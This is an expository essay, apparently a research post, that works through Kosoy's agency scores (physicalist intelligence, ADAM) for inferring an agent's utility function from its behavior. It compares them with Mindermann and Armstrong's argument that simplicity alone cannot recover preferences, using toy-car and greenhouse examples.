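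Another commenter objects to measures based on surprise because an optimizer would seem to stop being one as soon as we understood it well enough to predict it. The objection doesn't apply to Kosoy's score if we fix ξ in advance. Learning how Deep Blue works makes its moves less surprising to us, but it doesn't change the share of random policies that play as well.

### Scoring a program's source code

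In 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel applied the formula to computer programs, in a theory they called infra-Bayesian physicalism. The definitions so far treat the agent as separate from its environment, but this theory describes the whole universe from the outside, and the agent is one of the programs running in it.

Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy about the theory in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Kosoy explains there that an agent's source code is a program that takes its history as input and outputs its next action. So each source code G carries out some policy, which Kosoy and Appel write as G*. Their Definition 1.6 gives the program's "physicalist intelligence" as

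g(G) = −log Pr[Loss(G, π′) ≤ Loss(G, G*)],

where π′ is again a random policy from ξ. Loss(G, π) is the loss to expect if the program G responded to each history as the policy π would. The expectation uses a prior ζ over hypotheses about the universe, and ξ and ζ would both naturally be simplicity priors. Loss is a quantity that the agent wants to be low, so "at least as good" becomes "less than or equal to". Kosoy told Filan that the switch from utility to loss was only a more convenient notation. *PreDCA* gives the definition with utility, though its explanation in words has a slip. It describes the chance that a random policy does worse than G*, and the formula counts those that do at least as well.

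The loss depends on G as well as on the policy, because the theory identifies the agent in the universe by its code. If a hypothesis describes a universe that never runs G, then G's responses make no difference, so every policy has the same loss and G scores zero under that hypothesis. A selfish agent's loss also depends on what happens to that particular program. In the interview, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants the universe to run its code with the experience of a nice bath and tasty food as the input.

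Under this definition no program can have an infinite score. An infinite score would require a zero probability that a random policy does as well, but a simplicity prior always gives the program's own policy some weight. By the earlier bound, a program can't score much more than its length in bits. The older setting allowed ideal agents such as AIXI, whose policy no program can carry out. Such a policy can have an infinite score if no computable policy does as well. Under the current definition, an agent without source code has no score.

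Kosoy and Appel considered allowing programs that come with an unlimited table of ready-made answers. An ideal agent would then need a table listing its own best policy. But the table is part of the agent's code, so changing it can change the loss and therefore the best policy. It isn't obvious that any table can list the best policy for the agent that contains it.

They do expect that programs can have arbitrarily high finite scores once someone extends the theory from a fixed number of time steps to an unlimited one. Their candidate is a program that obtains its own source code by quining, a standard trick for making a program reproduce its own text. It then searches for a policy whose loss is within some small ε of the minimum, and follows it. With a smaller ε, fewer random policies should do as well. The scores would rise very slowly, though, because such a program is short and needs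 only a few more bits to specify a smaller ε.

Kosoy originally asked whether behavior alone reveals an agent's goals. The definition refers to the code as well, but Kosoy thinks this matters little because the code mainly identifies where the agent is. Agents in this theory also have a computer to experiment with, and counting the calculations they run on it as actions is a larger departure from the original question. Kosoy compares this part of the policy to an agent's conscious thoughts, which an outside observer would usually miss.

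Both versions of the score take the goal as given, which matters for anyone trying to infer it. Suppose the toy car turns left, right, right, left, right, left, left, right, left, right. If the utility function is the share of left turns, the car scores 0.68 bits. If it is a contrived function that rewards only that exact list, the car scores 10 bits, the same score that a car that always turns left gets on the share of left turns.

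## How is an unknown utility function recovered from the score?

The contrived function matches a real goal because the agency score charges nothing for the choice of utility function. Kosoy's remedy is to subtract the complexity of the utility function:

net score = agency score − K(U).

The observer then searches for the utility function with the highest net score and takes it as the policy's goal.

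### The ten turns, with a price on goals

Complexity depends on the programming language, so suppose the observer of the toy car uses one in which "all lists are equally good" takes 2 bits, and "the share of left turns" and "the share of right turns" take 3 bits each. A contrived function, which assigns 1 to one particular list and 0 to every other, takes 12 bits, 2 for the kind of function and 10 for the list. Lists with at most one right turn have shorter descriptions, so a contrived function for one of those takes only 8 bits.

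The table compares two cars. One turned left at every junction except the sixth. The other followed the irregular list, which has five lefts. Random policies are still uniform draws from the 1,024 lists.

| Utility function | Length in bits | Net score, nine lefts | Net score, irregular list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lists equally good | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Share of left turns | 3 | 3.54 | −2.32 |
| Share of right turns | 3 | −3.00 | −2.32 |
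| Exactly the list this car drove | 8 or 12 | 2 | −2 |

For the irregular car, the contrived function scores 10 bits but takes 12 bits to describe, so it is no better than supposing that the car has no preferences. For the other car, "the share of left turns" scores highest, which implies that the car wanted to go left and made one mistake. The alternative, that it wanted exactly this list of turns, including the right turn at the sixth junction, scores only 1.54 bits lower, and a slightly different description language could reverse the order.

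### From net scores to probabilities

*PreDCA* turns the same comparison into a probability for each utility function:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[E(π′) ≥ E(π)].

The numerator is the simplicity prior, and the denominator is the probability from the agency score. The base-2 logarithm of the right-hand side is the net score, so each extra bit of net score doubles a function's probability relative to the others. For the car with nine lefts, "the share of left turns" gets about 71%, the contrived function about 25%, and all other functions in the language share the remaining 4%. For the irregular car, no goal stands out, as we should hope. The contrived function and indifference get 21% each, the two turn-counting functions get 17% each, and the rest goes to contrived functions for lists that the car did not drive.

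The rule resembles Bayes' theorem but isn't quite an instance of it. Bayes' theorem would multiply the prior by the probability that an agent with goal U behaves this way. This rule instead multiplies the prior by a measure of how hard the behavior is to match, and it uses no model of how often agents make mistakes.

Subtracting K(U) also corrects for the size of the search. Someone who tries thousands of utility functions on a random policy will find one that fits by luck. For any single U, a policy drawn from the baseline has at most a 2⁻ᵏ chance of an agency score of k or more. To have k bits left after subtracting K(U), it needs an agency score of at least k + K(U), which has a chance of at most 2⁻ᵏ × 2^(−K(U)). The weights 2^(−K(U)) sum to at most 1 over all utility functions, so the chance that the policy has k bits left for at least one of them is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A random policy therefore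 has less than one chance in a thousand of having 10 bits left for any utility function, however many the observer tries.

When a policy does equally well on two goals, the rule favors the simpler one. A commenter on *PreDCA* thinks this could pick out the wrong utility function for a person. Suppose one utility function values happiness as certain chemical states in the brain, and another values happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser. An average person's behavior probably serves both about equally well, and the first is probably shorter to write down. If it is 50 bits shorter, the rule makes it 2⁵⁰ times as likely. The rule would then choose the second only if the person's behavior were at least 50 bits more impressive when judged by that function.

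### Why the baseline has to favor simple policies

The contrived function is harder to rule out than the toy example suggests. Suppose a car goes left at 900 of 1,000 junctions, and its 100 right turns follow no pattern. Against uniformly random lists, it scores about 535 bits on the share of left turns, or 532 after subtracting the bits needed to describe that function. About 2⁴⁶⁵ lists have at least 900 lefts, so picking out this car's list takes 465 bits, plus roughly 15 more to describe the set and the kind of function. The contrived function therefore scores 1,000 bits and takes about 480 to describe, which leaves a net score of about 520, a dozen bits behind. A longer trip hardly widens the gap, because specifying the right turns takes about as many bits as they remove from the agency score.

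If the slips do have a pattern, the contrived function scores higher. Another commenter on *PreDCA* points out that a person's brain has a description of fixed length, while the number of actions the person takes keeps growing. With a uniform baseline, the function "act exactly as this brain would" has a fixed complexity penalty, and its score rises with every action. It will eventually score higher than any real goal that the person pursues imperfectly.

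A reply in the same discussion goes further, arguing that the contrived function's probability grows without limit for any behavior if there are more than two actions to choose from. The reply assumes that each additional action taken adds one bit to the program for U. But specifying one of N equally likely actions takes log₂ N bits, which equals the gain from that action. The two cancel for patternless behavior, so the objection holds only for behavior that a short program can generate. That still includes human behavior, if a brain counts as a program.

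Kosoy uses a simplicity prior as the baseline. Under that baseline, no utility function can give a policy π much more than K(π) bits. The contrived function takes about K(π) bits to describe. It can't be much simpler than the policy, because a short addition to any program for the function recovers the policy by checking which action the function rewards at each point. Subtracting the function's description length therefore leaves a net score of about zero at best, for any policy and however long the observer watches.

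When Kosoy first described the idea, a commenter objected that a policy could seemingly never be much more complex than its utility function. A small wrapper program turns any policy into a reward function that rewards following it, and any trick for shortening the reward function shortens the policy too. Kosoy replied that the policy can't be much more complex than this contrived function. But other utility functions may be far shorter than the policy, and an observer who finds one on which the policy scores unusually well has found a real explanation of the policy's behavior.

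The 900-left car has no such explanation. Its list takes roughly 480 bits to describe, nearly all of which describe its mistakes. The 5-bit program "always left" does better, so the car scores at most 5 bits on left turns and nets at most 2.

### ADAM: searching over priors as well

So far the observer has known the prior ζ. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy drops that assumption and tentatively defines the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which searches for a utility function and a prior together:

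g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The reference machine M stands for the simplicity prior over environments that AIXI would use if it measured complexity with M. The minimum runs over every policy π′ whose expected utility under that prior is at least as high as π's, so the first term is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the observed one. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the utility function and the machine, so anything they have in common counts only once. The last section used g for the agency score, but from here on g means ADAM.

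The search would be worthless without the penalty for M, because Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make any computable policy optimal for a very simple utility function. Under such a prior, any departure from the policy leads to hell. The prior has to specify the policy, though, so a machine with that prior takes about K(π) more bits to describe than an ordinary one. For the relay that clicks at random a million times, the dogmatic prior and the contrived utility function each take about a million bits to describe, so neither yields any net score. An earlier definition of Kosoy's instead penalized the prior by its distance in bits from a standard simplicity prior.

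ADAM admits only computable utility functions. This excludes a contrived function that equals 1 only for an endless match, since no program can confirm an endless match in finite time. Commenters raised this on LessWrong, where Kosoy also posted *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (2023). Kosoy explained there that a program for U must halt with an answer within any given margin of error, so it can read only a finite part of the history. Computable utility functions are therefore continuous in Wyeth and Hutter's sense. A contrived function that subtracts more the earlier the first mismatch occurs is computable, and the argument against it is the same.

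Kosoy also lists three close relatives of g.

The first, g′, replaces the complexity of the simplest equally good policy with the agency score:

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ −log₂ Pr[E(π′) ≥ E(π)] − K(U, M) ].

The second, g″, replaces the maximum with an average over all utility functions and machines, weighted by simplicity:

g″(π) = log₂ of the sum over U and M of 2^(−K(U, M)) / Pr[E(π′) ≥ E(π)].

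Each term of the sum is a weight from the rule in *PreDCA*, with the machine added. So g″ measures the total support the behavior gives to all goals, while g′ counts only the best-supported goal. For the car with nine lefts, using the toy language and the uniform baseline, the weights add up to about 16.3, so g″ is about 4.0 bits, compared with 3.5 for g′.

The third, g₀, is for an observer who already knows the prior ζ. It keeps ζ fixed, searches only over U and penalizes only K(U). Kosoy suggests starting with g₀ to infer goals. The natural candidates for the agent's utility function are all those that reach or come close to the maximum.

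To prove that g′ is at most g plus a constant, take any U and M, and let σ be the simplest policy that does at least as well as π. The baseline gives σ a weight of at least 2^(−K(σ)), up to a constant factor, so the chance that a random policy does as well as π is at least that large. The agency score is therefore at most K(σ) plus a constant. Subtracting K(U, M) from both sides gives the inequality for this pair, and since the pair was arbitrary, it also holds for the maximum.

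The reverse can fail for a particular U and M. Suppose a thousand different policies do as well as π, each with a 30-bit program, and no policy with a shorter program does. Together they have a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, so the agency score is about 20 bits, 10 bits less than the length of the shortest program. A different U or M might close this gap, and Kosoy left open whether g, g′ and g″ always agree up to a constant.

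### How a policy can be more complex than its goal

To score high, a policy must serve some simple goal better than any simple policy does. High scores can seem impossible, because "the optimal policy for U and ζ" describes a policy in only K(U) + K(ζ) bits, plus a constant. That policy does at least as well as any other, so every policy would score about zero once K(U) and K(ζ) are subtracted. Kosoy initially concluded that the measure had to account for the computation a policy requires to be meaningful.

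The argument assumes that a program can compute the optimal policy, but no program can do this under AIXI's prior. Although the prior mixes computable environments, calculating the mixture would require knowing which programs eventually produce output, which no program can decide in general. A reference machine M can have a short description even though the prior it defines is uncomputable, so K(M) can be small while every policy that does well under the prior is complex.

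The argument holds for an ordinary computable prior, such as the one in the greenhouse example, so scores stay low. Scores also stay low if U depends on only a fixed number of steps. Kosoy notes in the LessWrong discussion that the optimal policy then has a finite description, which limits the score of any policy on that U. The toy car has only ten junctions, so its score could not have been high.

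### Why changing the machine matters little

Legg and Hutter's measure used one fixed reference machine, and in the greenhouse example a three-bit change was enough to reverse the ranking of heater controllers. ADAM uses one machine, M, to set the environment prior, and its search tries every possible M. It uses a separate machine to set the language in which the observer measures K.

If the observer changes that second machine, the invariance theorem implies that every K(π′) and every K(U, M) changes by at most some constant c. The search still covers the same utility functions and machines, with the same expected utilities, so each difference in the formula changes by at most 2c, and so does their maximum. Hibbard's machine, which made chess count for half of the total, is another candidate for M, and the length of its description counts against any explanation that relies on it.

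This does not hold for g₀, because its prior is fixed in advance. Changing the machine that defines ζ can move a policy from the bottom of the ranking to the top, as the prior about the exploding boiler did, and so change g₀ by a large amount. If only the machine that measures K changes, g₀ still changes by at most a constant.

Kosoy doesn't expect every policy's inferred utility function to stay the same when the machine changes, and says there is no canonical way to ascribe one to a rock. Kosoy hopes the function becomes stable as the score grows, and has stated part of this hope as a conjecture about uniqueness.

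### How high a policy can score

As with the agency score, a computable policy's complexity limits how high it can score, up to a constant. Kosoy interprets g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The bound also limits the search. An explanation that rates all outcomes equally always has a net score of about zero, so one with a much longer program than the policy's can't be the best. That leaves finitely many candidates, though no program can evaluate them all exactly. *PreDCA* describes a hypothetical AI that makes better and better guesses about such quantities.

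AIXI has an infinite score if no computable policy does as well under its prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior may just follow a simple program, and then its score is finite and low.

Some computable policies score almost as many bits as their complexity allows. Fix a simple U and M for which no computable policy is optimal, and set a target just below the best possible expected utility. Let π be the simplest computable policy that reaches the target. Any policy that does at least as well as π also reaches the target, so none of them is simpler than π. The first term in the definition is then exactly K(π), and g(π) is at least K(π) − K(U, M). Only finitely many policies have programs under a given length, and since none of them is optimal, they all miss the target once it is high enough. K(π) and g(π) therefore grow without limit as the target rises.

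This argument is weaker for g′, because every more complex policy that reaches the target adds to the probability and lowers the score. Kosoy slightly preferred g because g′ and g″ lacked a guarantee of this sort about computable policies.

The score can be too low for explicit optimizers. A commenter on LessWrong describes a program that approximates AIXI for a given U, with a setting n that controls how much computation it uses. If the computation grows explosively with n, the program can be a superb optimizer at n = 1,000, a setting that takes only about ten bits to write down. The whole program is then hardly longer than U plus a constant, so it scores low despite being about as agentic as a program can be. Kosoy accepted the point and called this version of ADAM a toy model, to be replaced by one that also accounts for how much computation a program uses.

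### Random policies and gaps between scores

Since g can't exceed K, only a long program can deterministically produce a policy with a high score. But a short program that copies a million coin tosses into a policy almost always produces one with a complexity of about a million bits. Kosoy still expects nearly all such policies to be unagentic. The first form of the conjecture was that the average score of policies generated by a random process is at most proportional to the complexity of the process.

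For g′, the earlier calculation about lucky searches gives something close to this. If the baseline is a mixture in which the process has a share w, then policies from the process net k bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ/w. A process that takes 20 bits to describe would have a share of about 2⁻²⁰, so it would produce a policy that nets 40 bits less than once in a million attempts. This bound on g′ doesn't guarantee the same bound on g, which can exceed g′.

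Another open question is which scores are possible. The scores of the policies built above rise without limit, but there might be wide gaps between one possible score and the next. Kosoy asks for a hierarchy theorem, which would give a function f, growing as slowly as possible, such that for every k some policy scores between k and k + f(k).

Kosoy also asks how much agency a small machine can have. A controller with n internal states can be described by a table that lists the next state and the action for each state and reading, so its complexity is at most on the order of n log n bits. For a heater controller with 1,000 states and two possible readings, the table has 2,000 entries of about 11 bits each, or 22,000 bits. Nobody knows whether such machines can score close to that limit.

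A commenter on LessWrong argued that a short program could try every machine up to a given size and imitate whichever performs best, so a short description would always do as well as the best machine. Kosoy answered that no program can measure performance under an uncomputable prior. A program could approximate it by building in some of the missing information, but it would then have to be longer.

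## Does a preference for simplicity rule out absurd goals?

Kosoy penalizes complex utility functions to favor simple goals over contrived ones. This is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), argue that an observer can't use simplicity to infer what people want without already knowing something about how rational they are. Most of their argument doesn't apply to Kosoy's method, but only because the method relies on more than simplicity.

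### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner maps reward functions to policies, and it describes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, that is, if someone who wants R and plans according to p would follow exactly that policy.

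Several pairs of goal and planner fit the greenhouse controller, which heats only after cold readings. It might want warmth and have a planner that assumes a warm greenhouse will stay warm. It might want cold and have a planner that always acts against that goal. Or it might want nothing and have a planner that simply heats after cold readings.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help. Some older ambiguities about rewards disappear when the observer sees an optimal agent act in many environments, but this ambiguity remains.

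Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π, there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. They compare the result with David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. Here the facts are a person's behavior, and the conclusion is a reward function, which specifies what a helper should bring about.

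The ambiguity matters to such a helper. A policy's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret any policy could have. This is because flipping the sign of a reward function swaps its best and worst policies.

Suppose a greenhouse owner who wants warmth gets 1 for each warm reading and −1 for each cold one, and an owner who wants cold gets the reverse. For the owner who wants warmth, always heating averages 0.8 an hour and never heating averages −0.6, a gap of 1.4. Whatever a helper does, its regrets under the two goals add up to 1.4, so one of them is at least 0.7. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted Mindermann and Armstrong's paper, thought that Everitt's team had already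 proved nearly all of its first theorem, and advised the pair to emphasize their work on simplicity instead.

### The shortest explanations are absurd

Theorems like this one, known as no-free-lunch theorems, usually lose their force once we give simpler hypotheses more weight. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this doesn't happen here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. Three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, turn out to be nearly as short as any compatible pair can be:

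- The *indifferent* planner follows π whatever the reward, and the reward is always 0. This person wants nothing.
- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. This person wants only to follow π.
- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. This person hates following π and always does it.

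The proof first shows that no compatible pair is much simpler than π, because a program that outputs the pair needs only a short addition to apply the planner to the reward function and output π. It then shows that a program for π needs only a short addition to output any of the degenerate pairs. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and the two additions total at most a hundred, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The result covers only programming languages in which these additions are short. A contrived language could make them long, or could give one chosen pair a one-bit program.

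A fourth pair is more worrying because it is built from the correct explanation. Let (p, R) be the sensible explanation of a person, and let −p be the planner that applies p to the negative of any reward function it is given. Applying −p to −R gives p(R), which is π. So the pair (−p, −R) is also compatible, but it assigns the person exactly the opposite goals, and its description is at most two minus signs longer.

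The obvious repairs fail too. An appendix to the longer version of the paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), considers several. Penalizing running time doesn't help, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as π, and so do the other two if the planner can read the reward function's code. Penalizing only the reward function's complexity favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is always 0. Penalizing only the planner's complexity favors the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an absurd explanation could use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

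### Is the sensible explanation longer?

These proofs don't show whether the sensible pair is itself among the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it isn't, mainly because it contains more information than the policy does. For every situation, it implies how far the person's choice falls short of the best one, and so how biased the person is. In an experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such effect, while a degenerate pair implies either no bias anywhere or the same bias at every step.

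They add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people gave different answers about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing between these judgments requires information that isn't in the policy. Philosophers and economists have tried for centuries to find a simple way to derive what people want from their behavior, without success.

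A critic on LessWrong accepted the theorems but thought these arguments weak. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy calculates what someone with that person's wants and biases would do. Then the sensible pair is about as short as a compatible pair can be, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because each adds a wrapper to that program. The sensible pair may be enormously complex, but that matters only if the policy is simpler. Extra information also doesn't always take extra bits. For example, any program that prints a number also contains a method of printing it, yet the number's complexity is defined as the length of the shortest such program. The critic thought Mindermann and Armstrong had not ruled out that the sensible pair is the shortest, but didn't believe that it is.

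Armstrong replied with an analogy. A zip file that unpacks into two pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first, unless the second is easy to work out from the first. Similarly, the sensible pair unpacks into the policy and the bias figures, so it is longer than the policy unless some simple calculation gets the bias from the behavior, and nobody has found one. The critic answered that this assumes the conclusion, and I agree. If the shortest program for the policy already computes the person's wants and biases, then also outputting the bias figures adds almost nothing to its length.

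Whether it does depends on how brains work. Another commenter would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads driving their behavior. The NIPS reviewer also called the assumption strong and unjustified in the submission, but found Mindermann and Armstrong's later explanation convincing. The published paper gives qualitative arguments for the assumption and leaves it as a conjecture.

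The critic also thought that the reasoning proves too much, because it would imply that Occam's razor is insufficient for physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws. An absurd physicist could start with a void and add a law that lists everything that will ever happen, or put the whole of history into the initial conditions and have a law that does nothing. Both explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest one, so by the same reasoning a preference for simplicity would not rule them out.

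*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but physicists can use either one. With preferences, the choice matters, because (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behavior but a helper who serves R does the opposite of one who serves −R. The critic objected that physicists want more than predictions, since laws also describe what would have happened in other circumstances. But the ambiguity remains even though Mindermann and Armstrong's observer already knows what the person would do in all circumstances.

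The sign flip is a problem even if the critic is right about the shortest program, because flipping a sign doesn't have to make a program longer. The critic pointed out that a theory with a pointless twist is longer than the theory alone, so a search that starts with the simplest candidates finds the plain version first. Even ten extra bits would cut the twisted version's weight to about a thousandth. But code that picks the lowest value is as short as code that picks the highest, and in the toy car's language "the share of left turns" and "the share of right turns" take 3 bits each. If the two versions did differ by a few bits, their order could reverse on another reference machine.

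Another commenter proposed using what people say about themselves. Someone who says that a more rational person would be exercising instead of watching TV seems to be identifying a mistake in their own behavior. Armstrong answered that speech is also behavior, and that the observer still has to assume something about when people tell the truth. Mindermann and Armstrong call such premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational that observation alone can't supply. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

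### The same explanations under Kosoy's score

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes Mindermann and Armstrong's conclusion to contrived utility functions. This explanation fits the greedy pair, whose reward function is contrived. The other absurd pairs work differently, but they also fail under Kosoy's score.

Suppose the shortest program for π takes 1,000 bits, the sensible goal takes 100 bits, and π has an agency score of 400 on that goal under a prior of the kind AIXI uses. The table ignores constants of a few bits.

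| Explanation | Length of planner and reward | Agency score | Length of utility function | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | 1,000 or more | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Sensible pair with signs flipped | 1,000 or more | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Indifferent | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1,000 | at most 1,000 | 1,000 | at most 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

An observer who judges planner-reward pairs by their total description length has no reason to choose the sensible pair. Kosoy's score has no planner. It measures how few policies do as well as π on a utility function, then subtracts a penalty for the complexity of that function alone. As we saw earlier, π scores zero before the penalty on a constant reward like the indifferent pair's, and the penalty for the greedy pair's contrived function roughly cancels the score π gets on it. Under the anti-greedy pair's reward,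 π is the worst policy, so every policy does at least as well. π therefore scores zero before the penalty, which still includes the length of a description of π.

The score also separates a goal from its opposite, because no policy π can score more than one bit on both U and −U. Every random policy does at least as well as π on U, on −U, or on both, so the probabilities of doing so on U and on −U add up to at least 1. At least one of them is therefore ½ or more, which corresponds to a score of at most one bit. If π scores 10 bits on U, it scores at most 0.0014 bits on −U.

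The short additions in Mindermann and Armstrong's proof are wrappers, like the one in the commenter's objection to Kosoy described in the last section. Kosoy replied that even a small overhead is too much, because a goal explains a policy only if the goal's description is much shorter than the policy's.

No planner–reward pair can achieve this, because the pair has to reproduce π exactly and so can't be much shorter than π. A utility function only has to be one on which few policies score as well as π does. In the table, the sensible goal takes 100 bits to describe and π takes 1,000, but the observer doesn't have to account for the bits describing the person's biases. Kosoy's method therefore doesn't depend on whether the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

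However, the sensible goal has this advantage only if the condition from the last section holds, that no short program can find a policy that serves the goal as well as π does. The condition doesn't hold for a heater controller in the simple greenhouse.

### What the score takes for granted

Suppose engineers build the toy car to turn left but accidentally cross two wires, so it turns right at all ten junctions. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, these turns are equally compatible with a goal of turning left and a reversed planner, or a goal of turning right and a good planner. Measured against uniformly random lists of turns, Kosoy's score is 10 bits for the goal of turning right and 0 for the goal of turning left, so the observer concludes that the car's goal is to turn right.

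This may be a reasonable answer for a car, but that is less clear for people. Mindermann and Armstrong warn that failing to achieve an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. A person who tries so hard to be liked that they annoy everyone may end up less popular than someone who acts at random. Kosoy's score would then not support the idea that this person wants to be liked.

Kosoy's rule that pursuing a goal means doing better at it than most policies is an assumption about planners. It excludes planners that do worse than chance, and no observation can establish it, because any observed behavior is also compatible with those planners. This makes it a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, so the method is consistent with their theorems. They hoped that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward would let observers infer the rest, and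 Kosoy's rule is a good candidate for one of these because it assumes so little about how people err.

A preference for simplicity may be too weak an assumption to rule out absurd goals. Armstrong told the critic that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would take their place. An observer who excluded all of those would have defined the sensible pair by hand. Kosoy's rule works better than a list of exclusions because it penalizes a utility function for any part of π that the function copies. For example, the explanation in which the agent is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest scores about zero.

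But an observer using this rule can still mistake a bias for a preference. Adding "chocolate is worth more after seeing a high number" to a person's utility function lengthens its description by some number of bits. If the addition raises the agency score by more than that, the observer will treat the bias as part of what the person wants.

Agents with opposite goals can also act the same way if their beliefs differ. In an example by Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice holds a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge his hand by his confidence. ADAM searches over priors as well as utility functions, so it has to consider both explanations, and both are short.

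Mindermann and Armstrong suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decisions. If she were a program, she might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is above half, or estimate it from Bob's behavior and call when it is below half. This helps only if we know what the variables in the program stand for. Kosoy's method can instead use the rest of Alice's policy, including what she would do if she saw Bob's cards, in which case the two goals recommend opposite plays. Mindermann and Armstrong agree that in practice we could tell what a human Alice wants this way, but note that doing so relies on many normative assumptions about people.

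Kosoy hoped to prove that a sufficiently agentic policy can't have two very different explanations. Kosoy conjectured that if two pairs of utility function and prior explained such an agent equally well, the best policy for one pair would also be nearly the best for the other. Kosoy presented this as opposing Armstrong's thesis that we can't deduce preferences from behavior alone.

A commenter objected that measuring agency wouldn't let us infer the agent's utility function U, since two different utility functions can have the same best policy. The commenter added that this is a basic, well-known result in decision theory, economics and philosophy, not Armstrong's thesis. Kosoy answered that the goal is to produce behavior that serves U, not necessarily to find U. If the agent's policy is already optimal, copying it is enough. The harder case is when the agent does the best it can with limited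 computing power, and a helper with more computing power wants to do better on the same goal.

Kosoy's standard seems right, and it fits Mindermann and Armstrong's own worry, because regret measures how badly a helper serves someone. Mistaking one utility function for another causes no regret if the helper's best actions are the same under both. The danger comes from utility functions that share the same best policy for the agent but have different best policies for the helper. Kosoy thought the conjecture as formally stated was probably false, but that another version might work.

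*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a more recent paper on learning rewards, cites Mindermann and Armstrong for the claim that simplicity is generally not enough to recover an agent's true preferences. It adds that methods based on behavior alone must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behavior, and can fail badly when those assumptions are wrong.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much an observer can infer, under particular assumptions, about the preferences of an agent that is still learning to act well. One such assumption is that the agent is a no-regret learner, which means that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. If the observer assumes nothing else, it can generally infer only the agent's preferred action in each state, because such an agent need not reveal how it ranks the actions it avoids.

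A Boltzmann-rational agent still chooses worse options, but exponentially less often the worse they are. An observer can bound the error in the reward function inferred from such an agent, and the bound depends on how often the agent visits each state. But to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational, an agent would have to know the value of every action exactly, which people don't. Kosoy's rule doesn't require this, but it doesn't yet have a comparable error bound.

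## What changes when computing power has a price?

ADAM ignores how long a policy's program runs, so a short program that searches very hard for high utility gets a low score. Kosoy's remedy is to count computation as well as program length.

### A strong optimizer with a low score

The LessWrong commenter who raised this objection started with a utility function U and a program that approximates AIXI for U, with a setting n that controls how much the program computes. The program consists of a general search procedure with a fixed length of c bits, a description of U, and the value of n, so its total length is about c + K(U) + K(n).

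n can be huge and still easy to write down. The commenter sets n = A(k, k), where A is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. Once the program contains a definition of A, specifying A(k, k) takes only about log₂ k more bits.

Let V be the utility function that gives the program its highest net score, with the machine M held fixed. The program is one of the policies that do as well as it does, so its score is at most c + K(U) + log₂ k − K(V). There are two cases.

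- If V is at most c bits simpler than U, the score is at most 2c + log₂ k.
- If V is simpler than that, aim the same search at V instead of U. The new program is about c + K(V) + log₂ k bits long. If it does at least as well on V as the original program does, the score is at most c + log₂ k.

With c = 500 and k = 1,000, the score can't exceed about 1,010 bits, however well the program pursues U. The second case assumes that a search aimed at V serves V at least as well as a search aimed at something else. The commenter offered this assumption as a heuristic, and it could fail for odd pairs of utility functions.

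This is consistent with the earlier proof that some computable policies score arbitrarily high. To net k bits, a policy has to outdo every program shorter than k bits, including programs that run for more than A(k, k) steps before they halt. A physical agent could do this only with built-in facts that no feasible computation yields, such as which long-running programs eventually halt.

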